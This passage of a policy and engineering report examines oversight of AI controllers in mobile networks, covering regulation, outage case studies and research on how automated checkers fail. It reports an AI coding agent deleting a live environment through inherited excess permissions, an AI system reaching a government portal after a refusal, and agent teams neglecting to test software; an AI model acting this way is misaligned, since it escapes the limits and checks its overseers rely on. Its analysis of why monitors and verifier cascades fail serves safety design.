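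An AI's ability to act directly is therefore evidence of a closer link between it and possible harm, but the draft doesn't make it a separate test. Switching the energy-saving rApp from advisory mode to automatic execution wouldn't by itself make it high-risk. Supporters of outside scrutiny can fairly call this a gap, because the switch also removes from the decision the engineer who might have noticed that cell 12 was needed.

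One of the draft's traffic examples gives them a stronger argument. The Commission describes an intelligent traffic control system whose malfunction could cause gridlock and obstruct ambulances, and calls the resulting risks "direct and immediate". By the same reasoning, blocking a call for an ambulance would seem to be a direct risk too. The final guidelines could settle the point with one example about emergency coverage.

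The purpose test may also subject a safeguard to stricter rules than the system it guards. Suppose an operator uses an AI validator to block sleep orders that would remove emergency coverage. Because the validator's purpose is to protect people, it is more likely to count as a safety component than the rApp that proposes the orders. A validator made only of fixed, human-written rules would probably fall outside the Act, because the legal definition of an AI system requires it to infer how to produce its outputs. Operators would therefore have a legal reason to prefer fixed rules, in addition to the technical reason that such rules can be easier to verify.

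The provider decides what a system is for, but the European Commission looks at the instructions, sales material and technical documents together. If a provider markets a general-purpose language-model agent for almost any task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission's draft treats those uses as part of the agent's purpose. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes the excluded use. An operator can also take on the provider's duties by changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, for example by turning a load predictor into a tool for protecting emergency calls.

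### What applies before December 2027

The high-risk duties for critical infrastructure were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows these standards is legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. Operators therefore have no harmonised standard for how robust a controller must be under Article 15.

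According to McCann FitzGerald, systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly or public authorities use them. New units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design remains unchanged. It is unclear whether nightly retraining counts as a change of design, even though a proof about the old weights may not hold for the new ones.

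In the meantime, European operators still have duties under NIS2, a 2022 EU directive that requires them to manage risks to their networks and report significant incidents. It also allows authorities to inspect larger operators and order independent audits. These rules apply whether a person, a script or a neural network made a network change, so they can cover a faulty AI decision even if the AI Act doesn't treat the system as high-risk.

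### Britain and the United States

The British approach depends more on results than on classifying AI systems. Ofcom (2026), the communications regulator, says in its AI strategy for 2026/27 that companies may deploy AI without its approval if they are confident they can do so responsibly. An operator could therefore let the energy-saving rApp act automatically, but would remain responsible if coverage disappeared.

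Ofcom's resilience guidance sets out what it expects of operators, including on change management and automation. One of its measures, "user-hours lost" (described earlier), applies to an AI error just as it does to a cut cable. Ofcom is also studying how operators use AI to manage networks, including whether anyone can explain the AI's decisions and who is accountable for them. The results may lead to new expectations in later guidance.

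In the same strategy, Ofcom lists network control by AI agents as a "potential future use case". It expects agents to act within set limits on well-understood problems, with people overseeing riskier interventions. It also warns that errors could spread through critical infrastructure, and that an operator may struggle to report an incident properly if nobody can explain why the agent acted. A log of the evidence the agent acted on would address much of the concern about reporting. The agent's own explanation would be a weaker substitute, because it may be plausible but wrong.

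Ofcom has unusually strong powers to check what operators tell it. Under the Communications Act 2003, as amended in 2021, operators must reduce the risk of anything that compromises a network's availability, including accidents. Ofcom can order an operator to run particular tests or have someone else run them. It can also interview staff, inspect documents and enter business premises. These legal powers come closest to what supporters of outside scrutiny want, but they produce evidence about an AI controller only if Ofcom uses them to test one.

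American rules have focused on making operators report failures. When the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) extended its outage rules to mobile networks in 2004, it required reports on outages that lasted at least 30 minutes and potentially affected at least 900,000 user-minutes. The final report had to identify the cause, and the FCC kept the reports confidential.

If 300 people in cell 12 lose service from midnight to five, a simple count gives a loss of 90,000 user-minutes, a tenth of that threshold. An AI could make the same mistake in a different valley each night without causing a single reportable outage. Reporting rules written for large failures also need to cover small failures with a common cause, for example through a yearly total for each automated system.

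The FCC tried a different method in 2013, after storms had cut off emergency calls. It began requiring a senior officer at each company that delivers such calls to call centres to certify every year that the company had taken reasonable steps on backup power, separate cable routes and network monitoring. The rule shows how a regulator can restore the personal accountability that disappears when no engineer approves a change, although it didn't concern AI or radio coverage. An officer could similarly certify that the operator had tested its gate against lost emergency coverage.

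### Japan's proposal for shared testing

Legal powers are of little use if nobody knows how to test the system. NICT, Japan's national research institute for communications technology, argues that ordinary testing no longer works well once AI takes part in control. NICT's *AI-Native Networks White Paper* (2026) identifies three premises of conventional testing that fail:

- Testers can isolate the thing they are testing.
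- They can fix the conditions and get the same result again.
- They can trace a result back to the decision that caused it.

NICT illustrates the first and third with two companies that share an edge node, a small computing site close to users. The mobile operator's AI changes how the node handles traffic because demand is rising, while a cloud company's AI simultaneously moves work onto the node because its own data centre is short of power. Each decision makes sense for the company that made it, but together they overload the node, a problem that testing either AI alone wouldn't reveal.

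Investigators would then have trouble finding the cause. The two companies keep logs in different formats and at different levels of detail, so it would be difficult to compare the information each AI had when it made its decision. NICT adds that if either model has been trained further since the failure, running it again may produce a different decision.

It makes a similar point about a router that switches traffic to another path. The instruction may reflect one AI's traffic forecast, another AI's shortage of processors, and a power limit at a data centre. Testers could confirm that the router forwards packets as specified without learning whether the change of path was sensible.

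NICT overstates the case for some systems. An operator can make a controller's decisions repeatable by freezing its weights and saving every input and any random values it used. VeriFlow, a shield's arithmetic and a small neural network all give results that another engineer can reproduce. The second premise fails mainly for controllers that keep learning or whose inputs nobody saved, and both conditions are design choices. Isolation is harder to restore, because an operator can't freeze another company's AI.

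NICT proposes a "Verification Collaboration Platform", independent of any equipment or platform supplier, where operators, AI suppliers, cloud companies, users and public bodies would test their systems together under shared conditions. It suggests recording the time of a decision separately from the time it takes effect, so that investigators can tell a bad decision from a late one. NICT also wants tests of how several controllers affect one another, rules for stopping in unforeseen conditions, and mock attacks that cross company boundaries.

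The work would proceed in three phases. Operators would first use AI for a few tasks and run it alongside rule-based control to compare the two. Several companies would then test their systems on the shared platform, and the results would inform regulation. Finally, operators would give AI more tasks and more autonomy as tests confirmed that each extension was safe and effective.

The comparison with rule-based control may be the most useful part. In the test of VeriRAN, fixed capacity shares caused far fewer violations than an AI agent without a shield. A supplier might leave such results out of its publicity, but a neutral test with the same traffic for every system would make them harder to hide.

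But the platform is still a proposal, and NICT leaves open who should pay for verification. The participants would also supply many of the test conditions, and each would benefit from conditions that suit its product. A shared test network would differ from the real ones, so passing its tests would justify a staged rollout rather than immediate full deployment.

### What industry standards examine

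Industry bodies already have ways to describe and test parts of an automated network. 3GPP's specification TS 28.105 covers the management of AI models, from training and testing to use. The O-RAN Alliance publishes a threat analysis that includes poisoned training data and altered models, and it has a separate programme in which approved laboratories test equipment. TM Forum validates autonomy levels. Each body's work covers something different, though an operator may cite all three when asked whether its AI is safe.

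| Scheme | Evidence | Who examines it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3GPP TS 28.105 | reports on a model's performance in training and testing | the operator's management system and staff | whether rare errors fall on essential cells |
| O-RAN threat analysis | a list of threats, the assets at risk and possible protections | suppliers and operators, for their own products and networks | whether a particular network has effective protections |
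| O-RAN certificates and badges | laboratory results on whether equipment follows the specifications and works with other suppliers' equipment | approved test centres | whether an application's decisions are safe |
| TM Forum level validation | an assessment of how much of a task runs without people | the operator and TM Forum | how often the automated decisions are wrong |

A model could score 99.9% in a test under the 3GPP specification and still get cell 12 wrong. In a test on 10,000 cells, that score means ten errors, and leaving a city booster on needlessly counts the same as leaving a valley without emergency coverage. The operator would need a separate score for the cells whose loss would do the most harm.

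The O-RAN threat analysis covers deliberate attacks, which ordinary performance tests can miss. For example, an attacker might add false records to the training data so that the rApp learns to treat certain coverage cells as boosters. Listing this threat doesn't show whether the operator's system can withstand it, so an outsider would want to see what happened when the operator tried the attack on a copy of its system.

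A high autonomy level is the easiest of these results to mistake for a safety rating. An operator can raise its level by removing approvals without improving its gate. Publishing the rate of harmful decisions and the number of rollbacks alongside the level would help customers and regulators distinguish autonomy from safety.

### The case against more outside checks

Companies object first to the cost. According to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, more than 110 EU-based businesses were among those that lobbied for a two-year pause in enforcing the high-risk rules. EU lawmakers partly agreed, acknowledging in the July amendment that delays in standards and national arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Much of the cost is also fixed, so a rural operator with 30,000 customers may have to pay nearly as much for an audit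 as a national operator that can spread the cost over 30 million.

External review could also delay improvements, including safety fixes. If a review took three months and the operator retrained its controller every week, about 13 new versions would be waiting by the time the first one passed. An operator that found a fault in the running version might have to keep using that version while the fix was reviewed, or switch to simpler control that wastes energy.

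This is a good argument against external approval of every version, but a weaker one against outside scrutiny in general. An examiner could review the invariants, the gate and the rollback system, which change much less often than the model. The operator could then retrain the model freely behind the gate, as long as it reported changes to the gate. It could also apply emergency fixes at once and submit them to the examiner afterwards.

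It is harder to answer the objection that outside checks may test only paperwork. The EU's first harmonised standard concerns quality management, so a company can follow it by having good procedures for developing and supervising AI. Good procedures help, but an operator could document every step correctly while its database wrongly listed cell 12 as a booster. Auditors often find documents easier to assess than a live network, and a company under pressure will tend to improve whatever the auditors assess.

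Giving outsiders better evidence carries a security risk. A list of cells that provide the only emergency coverage in their areas would help a regulator test the gate, but it would also show an attacker which cells to disable. Detailed logs and network maps pose the same problem. Examiners can reduce the risk by working on the operator's premises and publishing only totals, but the public then has to trust the examiners.

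A practical test would avoid much of the paperwork. An examiner could measure coverage in places of its own choosing and find 50 cells that are unsafe to switch off. It would then submit an order to put each one to sleep, with the gate set so that no order took effect. If the gate refused all 50, the examiner could be 95% confident that it would wrongly allow fewer than about 6% of such orders, provided the 50 were a fair sample. If the gate allowed any, the operator would know which record or rule to correct. The operator couldn't prepare for the test by writing a better procedure. In Britain, Ofcom already has the power to order such a test.

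## Whether the check itself can be trusted

Advocates of human approval point out that every alternative to a human reviewer relies on another checker, such as a verifier, a gate or a stop rule, which can also fail. Opponents reply that people miss errors too, as the radiologists did when the AI's suggestions were wrong. Looking at how checkers fail, and whether a person would have done better, helps settle the argument.

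A software checker can let a harmful change through in four ways, which the order for cell 12 illustrates.

| What is wrong with the checker | How cell 12 could go to sleep | What could reveal the fault in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Its specification omits a condition | the gate protects busy cells, but no rule mentions emergency coverage | test orders based on past outages |
| Its data are wrong or stale | a nine-day-old record shows a working neighbour | signal measurements from the valley |
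| It has a bug | the gate treats a missing record as a "yes" | bad orders and missing records, sent on purpose |
| It shares a blind spot with the AI that made the proposal | both infer from an old planning document that cell 12 is a booster | errors that this AI has made before |

Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the others. Fresher data won't help a gate catch coverage problems if it has no rule about coverage, and a complete set of rules won't help if a bug makes the gate skip one.

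Facebook, the Canadian operator Rogers and Amazon have each had a large outage in which a check failed, and official or first-hand accounts exist for all three. These outages involved ordinary automation and human commands, not AI, but the failed checks resemble the ones operators now want to apply to AI.

### Facebook, October 2021

During routine maintenance of the network that links Facebook's data centres, a command meant to measure available capacity disconnected all of them. Facebook's software for auditing such commands should have stopped this one, but a bug let it through, according to the company's account, which Data Center Dynamics quotes.

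A second automatic rule then made things worse. Facebook's name servers, which tell other computers where to find its services, could no longer reach the data centres. According to Communications of the ACM, the servers responded by withdrawing the routes that other networks used to reach them, which made them unreachable even though they were still running. Such a rule makes sense when one site loses its connection, because other sites can answer instead, but it does harm when every site loses contact at once.

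The outage lasted about seven hours. Employees couldn't get into their offices or use the company's security login, which slowed the repair.

Nobody outside the company can say with confidence whether a reviewer would have caught the command, because Facebook never identified the command, the audit tool or the bug, and declined to add anything when Communications of the ACM asked. The command was supposed only to measure capacity, and a colleague who expected it to do only that might well have approved it. Testing the command on a model of the network would have been a better safeguard, provided the model reproduced the command's actual effects.

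### Rogers, July 2022

Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), written for Canada's regulator, describes an outage during a seven-phase upgrade of Rogers' core network. The first five phases had gone well. In the sixth, at 4:43 a.m. on 8 July, staff tidying up the configuration of some routers deleted a filter that limited how many Internet routes those routers passed on to the core. Within two minutes, core equipment began to fail because the flood of routes had exhausted its processors and memory. More than 12 million customers lost service, many of them couldn't call 911, and full restoration took until the next morning.

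Rogers initially rated the upgrade as high-risk. But because earlier changes had succeeded, its risk algorithm lowered the rating to medium for later changes and to low for the one that caused the outage. A low rating meant no extra scrutiny, higher-level approval or laboratory test. A separate audit of the change also failed to flag the deletion.

The algorithm seems to have worked as designed, so the fault was in its specification, which treated success in one phase as evidence about a different kind of change in the next. Even if the phases had been alike, five successes would have been weak evidence, because a process that fails 45% of the time still has a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

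An operator that gives an AI agent more authority because of its good record could make the same mistake. Ten thousand successful sleep orders are very weak evidence that the agent's first change to a routing filter will be safe. In Xona Partners' view, Rogers should have treated this kind of change as high-risk and tested it in a laboratory, regardless of how earlier phases had gone. A risk score can apply this principle by giving each type of change a minimum score that past successes cannot lower.

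A human reviewer with the right expertise would plausibly have caught the error. Rogers staff themselves decided to delete the filter. The routers on either side of it came from different manufacturers, whose equipment can behave differently by default, so a reviewer would have needed to know both. The low rating removed the steps most likely to involve such a specialist.

Engineers can limit how much routing data a core router accepts, but Rogers hadn't set this limit. Xona Partners concluded that it could have prevented the failure. A limit like this is especially useful with AI because it works even if nobody understood the change or predicted the AI's mistake.

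Repair was slow because the network that engineers used to manage the equipment depended on the core that had failed. Staff couldn't read the error logs at first and took about 14 hours to find the cause. They had also made several changes that night, so it was hard to tell which one to reverse. An AI that makes hundreds of changes an hour would make that search harder, unless its log shows which devices each change affected.

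### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

At Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, the result of a check went out of date before anything used it. The failure occurred in the software that tells customers' computers where to find DynamoDB, a database that many other services depend on.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two programs, the Planner and the Enactor. The Planner regularly produces a plan listing the equipment that should receive requests. Three independent copies of the Enactor apply these plans to a set of address records. Each copy checked only once, before it began applying a plan, that the plan was newer than the last one applied. On 19 October, one copy had unusually long delays.

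| Step | Delayed Enactor | Second Enactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | confirms that its plan is newer than the one in use | |
| 2 | keeps retrying several updates | applies a much newer plan to every record |
| 3 | writes its old plan over the newer one in the main record | starts a clean-up that deletes very old plans |
| 4 | | deletes the old plan, which is now in use |

Deleting the plan removed every address from the main record at 11:48 p.m. It also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to correct the record by hand. They identified the problem within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but other services that depended on DynamoDB had trouble until the following afternoon. AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault.

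A human approver would almost certainly not have helped. At step 1, the delayed plan was newer than the one in use, so the approver would have had no reason to object. Waiting for approval would also have lengthened the gap between the check and the update, which makes this kind of failure more likely.

It would have been safer to compare versions at the moment of each update, as Liu and colleagues' gate does, and to stop the clean-up from deleting any plan in use. In *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a conference talk about the failure, Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team discusses formal modelling as one of the lessons. A formal model lets software search the possible orders of events, including ones too rare to appear in ordinary tests, but engineers still have to include long delays in the model.

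Later that day, the health checks that AWS uses to remove faulty equipment also caused trouble. They began testing new servers before those servers had received their network settings, so healthy equipment alternately failed and passed the checks. The extra work slowed the health checks, which then triggered the automatic removal of more capacity, and engineers had to turn off the automatic removal. AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity can be removed by one load balancer, which spreads requests among servers. A system that takes apparently faulty cells out of service would need a similar limit.

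AWS had also designed its customer support site to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. This time the system responded, but with invalid answers, and the site locked out legitimate users. Operators should therefore plan for a check that gives wrong answers as well as one that fails to respond.

### Service failures linked to AI agents

There is much less public evidence about outages caused by AI agents, and Amazon disputes the best-known case. In December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a system that customers used. The Decoder reports that four people told the Financial Times that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that a 13-hour interruption followed. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant’s mistake* (2026) adds that the agent typically needed approval from two people. But it had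 inherited its operator's elevated permissions, and a configuration error gave it more access than intended.

Amazon replied in February 2026 that the cause was user error (misconfigured access controls), not AI. It said the event affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. Employees had also told the newspaper about a second incident, involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

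The two accounts of the Kiro incident are largely compatible. Amazon didn't deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper's sources also described a permissions error. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same access could have done the same damage. But an experienced engineer would probably have hesitated before deleting a live system, and a second engineer reading the proposal would probably have objected. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

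Another dispute followed in March. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before the meeting that was to discuss them. Amazon answered that the incidents were all in its retail business, that only one involved an AI tool, and that AI-written code caused none of them. By Amazon's own account, an engineer in that case followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Neither the tool nor the engineer who was supposed to judge its advice caught the outdated information.

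In a sceptical commentary, *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026) treats Amazon's replies as defensive rather than informative. Without the full internal reviews, outsiders can't determine how much the AI contributed in either case.

Most of the stated causes of a run of outages in November 2026 were ordinary, though the outages prompted more speculation about AI. Microsoft blamed its outage partly on a latent defect in a network fix and said AI and agents were not the cause, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). A network failure at the US aviation regulator stopped flights across the country for more than four hours. *FAA pauses router installations nationwide after tech issue caused Friday's ground stop* (Revell, 2026) traces it to a faulty router. *‘The whole internet screams at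 once’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the research chief of Downdetector, which collects outage reports from users, saw "a bit of a coincidence" and a falling trend.

AI may have contributed indirectly to some of these failures, because models now find security flaws so quickly that staff struggle to test all the fixes. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked badly applied fixes to outages at several banks and the National Security Agency, though JPMorgan Chase, one of those banks, blamed a software bug. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a fix "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". If so, human approval failed because proposals arrived faster than people could examine them, as the calculation of reviewers' workload would predict.

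Surveys don't establish a cause either. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) cites a survey in which 78% of 200 engineering leaders reported more incidents traceable to AI-written code. Separate data from 22,000 developers showed a 31.3% rise in unreviewed changes. As paddo notes, neither source links the review of a particular change to a later failure.

No operator appears to have published an account of a telecoms outage caused by an AI agent's change. This is only mildly reassuring, because few agents yet have the authority to make such changes, and companies decide how much to reveal about their own failures. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects trouble as companies put agents in charge of responding to faults, which amounts to automatic control. He considers AI agents the most complex software ever built.

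### How often models make the same mistakes

An AI model used to check another can process free text and detect problems for which nobody wrote a rule. But it helps only with errors that the two models don't share.

Models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Picking at random among three wrong answers would have produced a match a third of the time. The overlap was greater between models from the same developer or with the same architecture. It was also greater between more accurate models, so better models may make fewer mistakes but still make the same ones.

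A model is particularly poor at catching its own errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. For all six, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the model had written it itself. At those ratios, a checker that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 37% and 68% of its own.

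An operator should therefore at least use a different model as the checker. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written the material, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these reviews with one by a different model raised the figure to 56.7%. However, this wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than from using a different model. The two models together also missed more than two in five errors, although newer models would probably find more.

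In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), pairs of models judged the same claims. With one method of reading the models' internal states, the correlation between their errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. But choosing models from different families didn't reduce the errors that go undetected because both models agree. An operator without the right answers can't tell whether two models that agree are both right or both wrong.

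Using a different type of model as the check may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of automated grader. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. The cause isn't clear. The graders may all have read the instructions too literally, or the human markers may have followed conventions that nobody wrote down. In the second case, the problem would be an incomplete specification, which changing the model would not fix.

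### Why more checkers may not help

Suppose a bad proposal must get past k checkers, all of which have to accept it. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) describes each error by α, the probability that a checker accepts it. All k checkers then accept that error with probability α^k, so the share of bad proposals that get through is the average

E[α^k]

over all the errors the AI makes. This average depends heavily on whether some errors are much harder to notice than others. In both columns below, a single checker accepts 10% of bad proposals. In the middle column, every error has the same 10% chance. In the last column, 5% of the errors are invisible to every checker (α = 1), and the others have an α of about 5.3%.

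| Checkers | All errors equally visible | 5% of errors invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% |

With three checkers, 1,000 bad proposals lead to one harmful change in the first case and 50 in the second, and adding more checkers would barely reduce the 50. A test with random planted errors could miss this problem, so according to the paper, the test should use errors the proposing AI itself makes.

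Majority voting has a similar weakness, because it helps less when checkers make the same errors. *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) simulated votes by checkers that were each wrong 35% of the time. Five independent votes raised accuracy, averaged over good and bad items, from 66% to 77%. When the wording of the checkers' instructions was a common cause of their errors, accuracy reached only 71%. When most of the errors were deliberately made to coincide, five votes were slightly worse than one. The strength of the correlation between errors also differed across these simulations, so they don't show which cause of shared errors does the most harm.

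### Agents that leave the checking to others

Several agents may also check less carefully than one. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000, but the data made it impossible to do both. In some runs, a single agent did all the work, while in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents based on the same model.

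The teams' software missed more cases than a single agent's. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and about 35 points lower with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points lower with two less capable models.

Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they discovered fewer of its failures. When they saw one, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across all the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. The gap shrank to 4 points once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and attempted a repair.

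Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. This raised the score by 32 points over an ordinary team. The written requirements alone gave a smaller gain and didn't lead agents to test more.

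In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and there was weaker evidence that neglected checking caused the gap. All the agents were Claude models, another Claude model judged their behaviour from transcripts, and neither task involved a network, so the size of the effect in network control is unknown.

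Agents that each check one part of a decision could easily miss its overall effect. One agent might confirm that cell 12 is empty, another that the order has the right format, and a third that the neighbouring cell can take the extra load. All three would be right, but none would have checked whether anyone in the valley could still make a call. Appointing a safety lead would make one agent responsible for that question, but the lead could still miss the same things as the others.

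### Dividing the work between rules and models

Fixed rules should decide whatever a program can test directly, such as the age of a record, the number of awake cells covering a place, or whether a setting has changed since approval. Rules have bugs and gaps too, but engineers can read them, and a corrected rule doesn't repeat the old error. A fixed rule for emergency coverage also runs on every order, however many other checkers there are.

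The software that enforces these rules has to be outside the agent's control. Pearce mentions an AI system that accessed an Australian government portal after its first request was refused. Kiro's inherited permissions similarly let it act without the usual approvals. Refusing an agent's order is useful only if the agent has no other route to the equipment, so an agent needs its own narrow permissions instead of its operator's.

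Models are better suited to searching for problems than to giving final approval. A model can read maintenance notes and old outage reports, suggest an invariant that nobody has written down, or look for a harmful order that the gate would accept. An engineer can then check each suggestion and turn the good ones into rules.

Amazon's Kiro team divides its own work in a similar way. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms and recommends what to do next, while an engineer decides. The agent only reads data in 96.9% of its tool calls, and a gate can control the rest. *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (Palcuie, 2026), by a reliability engineer at Anthropic, gives a reason to keep the engineer. It finds that the company's models are excellent at searching logs but still confuse correlation with causation.

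If a model judges individual orders, it should be able to stop an order or send it to a person, but not approve one that a rule has refused. EvidenceNet limits its verifier in this way. If the model then misses a bad order, the operator is no worse off than with the rules alone, as long as nobody has relaxed the rules because the model is there.

The remaining problem is false refusals. Suppose the model wrongly stops 2% of harmless orders. If the operator puts forty cells to sleep each night, about one will stay awake unnecessarily. In a storm with 30,000 antenna adjustments, the model would hold up 600 of them while people waited for coverage. The operator could therefore let the model block energy-saving orders but not orders that restore lost service.

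Independent data may matter more than a different model, because three models that read the same planning database would all inherit its mistake about cell 12.

The checker also needs testing whenever it changes. An operator can run a new version of a gate beside the old one and have engineers examine every order on which the two disagree. The tests should also include delayed data, missing data and invalid answers, because the checks at AWS failed under conditions like these.

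## Decisions that are safe alone and harmful together

Most of the checks described so far compare one proposal with the network's current state. But an operator may run several control applications that change the network at the same time. Two proposals can then each pass these checks and still cause harm together, even if the specification is complete, the data are fresh and the gate has no bugs.

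In older mobile networks, one supplier usually wrote all the automatic functions and could design them to work together. O-RAN applications from different suppliers have no standard way to exchange information about their goals.

### Three kinds of conflict

Wadud, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks*, review 106 papers using O-RAN's three categories:

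- In a direct conflict, two applications set the same parameter to different values. One example is the handover offset, which shifts the point at which phones move from one cell to the next. A load-balancing application lowers it to move users out of a crowded cell, while another application raises it to stop phones from switching too early. The later order wins, and the first application tries again.
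- In an indirect conflict, the applications set different parameters that have a known effect in common. Antenna tilt and the handover offset both move the border between two cells.
- In an implicit conflict, nobody has recorded the connection, and it shows up only as worse performance. An energy-saving application switches off part of a cell's capacity, the cell becomes congested, and nothing in the data of the application that manages service quality explains why.

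Software can detect a direct conflict in advance by comparing the targets of two orders. To detect an indirect conflict, it also needs a list of what each parameter affects. It can detect an implicit conflict only after the harm has begun.

Whether a conflict is indirect or implicit depends on the operator's records. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) gives energy saving and load balancing as an example of an implicit conflict, with traffic load as the measurement that gets worse. If an operator had recorded that both applications affect load, it could treat the same conflict as indirect and catch it in advance.

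### Two applications and three cells

Suppose cells A, B and C are at 95%, 55% and 30% of their capacity, and no cell should exceed 90%. Total traffic stays constant, and users take up the same share of capacity in whichever cell serves them. Two applications read the loads once a minute:

- The energy-saving application puts C to sleep if B can take over C's load and stay at or below 90%. It wakes C if B goes above 90%.
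- The load-balancing application compares A with B and moves half the difference to the less busy cell.

At the start, the energy-saving application predicts that B will rise to 85%, and the load-balancing application predicts that A and B will both end up at 75%. Both orders pass, but B then receives 30 points of load from C and 20 from A, which brings it to 105%, more than it can carry.

| Minute | A | B | C | Energy-saving order | Load-balancing order |
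|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 55% | 30% | put C to sleep | move 20 points from A to B |
| 1 | 75% | 105% | asleep | wake C | move 15 points from B to A |
| 2 | 90% | 60% | 30% | put C to sleep | move 15 points from A to B |
| 3 | 75% | 105% | asleep | wake C | move 15 points from B to A |

Minute 3 is the same as minute 1, so the cycle never ends, and B is overloaded every other minute. Each order in the table would pass if it were checked on its own.

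The cycle disappears if the applications act in turn and take new measurements in between. If load balancing goes first, A and B settle at 75%, and C stays on because B has no room for C's users. If energy saving goes first, C goes to sleep, and A and B settle at 90%. The first result leaves spare capacity and the second saves electricity, but neither application has information about which the operator would prefer.

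A gate could also prevent the overload by keeping track of the decisions it has approved. After approving the order for C to sleep, it would count B at 85% before any measurement showed the rise, and would then reject a decision to add another 20 points. Checking decisions one at a time can therefore be enough if the operator has recorded the relevant quantity and the gate keeps a running total of it.

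Comparing orders in pairs is less reliable. If three applications each issue an order to add 15 points to B, any two orders would bring it to 85%, but all three would bring it to 100%.

### What happens on test networks

Direct conflicts are easy to reproduce with real radio equipment. In *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025) ran two xApps that each set the capacity shares of two slices every ten seconds. The first favoured a priority slice, and the second split capacity evenly. With two phones in the priority slice and one in the other, the first xApp's formula gives the priority slice 58% of capacity, and the second's gives it 50%. Even this small disagreement made download speeds swing widely. When the controller always rejected the second xApp's conflicting orders, the typical variation in a phone's speed fell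 from 2.96 to 0.65 megabits per second, averaged over ten runs with rejection and ten without. Average speed rose slightly.

An indirect conflict is harder to demonstrate. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) used working 5G software with a simulated radio link and two simple rule-based agents. One agent enlarged a protected slice's quota whenever its delay was too long. The other lowered a cap on the cell's total capacity whenever too much went unused, so it treated the spare capacity that the first agent needed as waste.

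They then added an arbiter with three rules. The quotas must fit within the cap, no agent may change a setting within eight seconds of its last change, and very small changes don't count. Eight seconds is slightly longer than the estimated seven seconds an agent needs to see the effect of a change. If two proposals conflict, the arbiter chooses the one that restores a promised level of service.

| Arrangement | Average swing in the cap, in blocks of capacity | Ordinary slice below its speed target | Protected slice above its delay target |
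|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings | 0 | 0.6% | 82.8% |
| Delay agent alone | 0 | 55.0% | 81.7% |
| Both agents | 8.4 | 40.2% | 84.5% |
| Both agents with arbiter | 0.4 | 0.3% | 92.9% |

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang conclude that the agents together cause instability that neither causes alone. Their results only partly support this. The ordinary slice was harmed most when the delay agent ran alone, so one agent was enough to cause that harm. Only the energy agent can move the cap, so the cap could not have moved without it, and no run tested the energy agent alone. In three of the five runs, the cap moved again during a second rise in traffic. This is consistent with a conflict, but three of five runs is too few to settle the matter.

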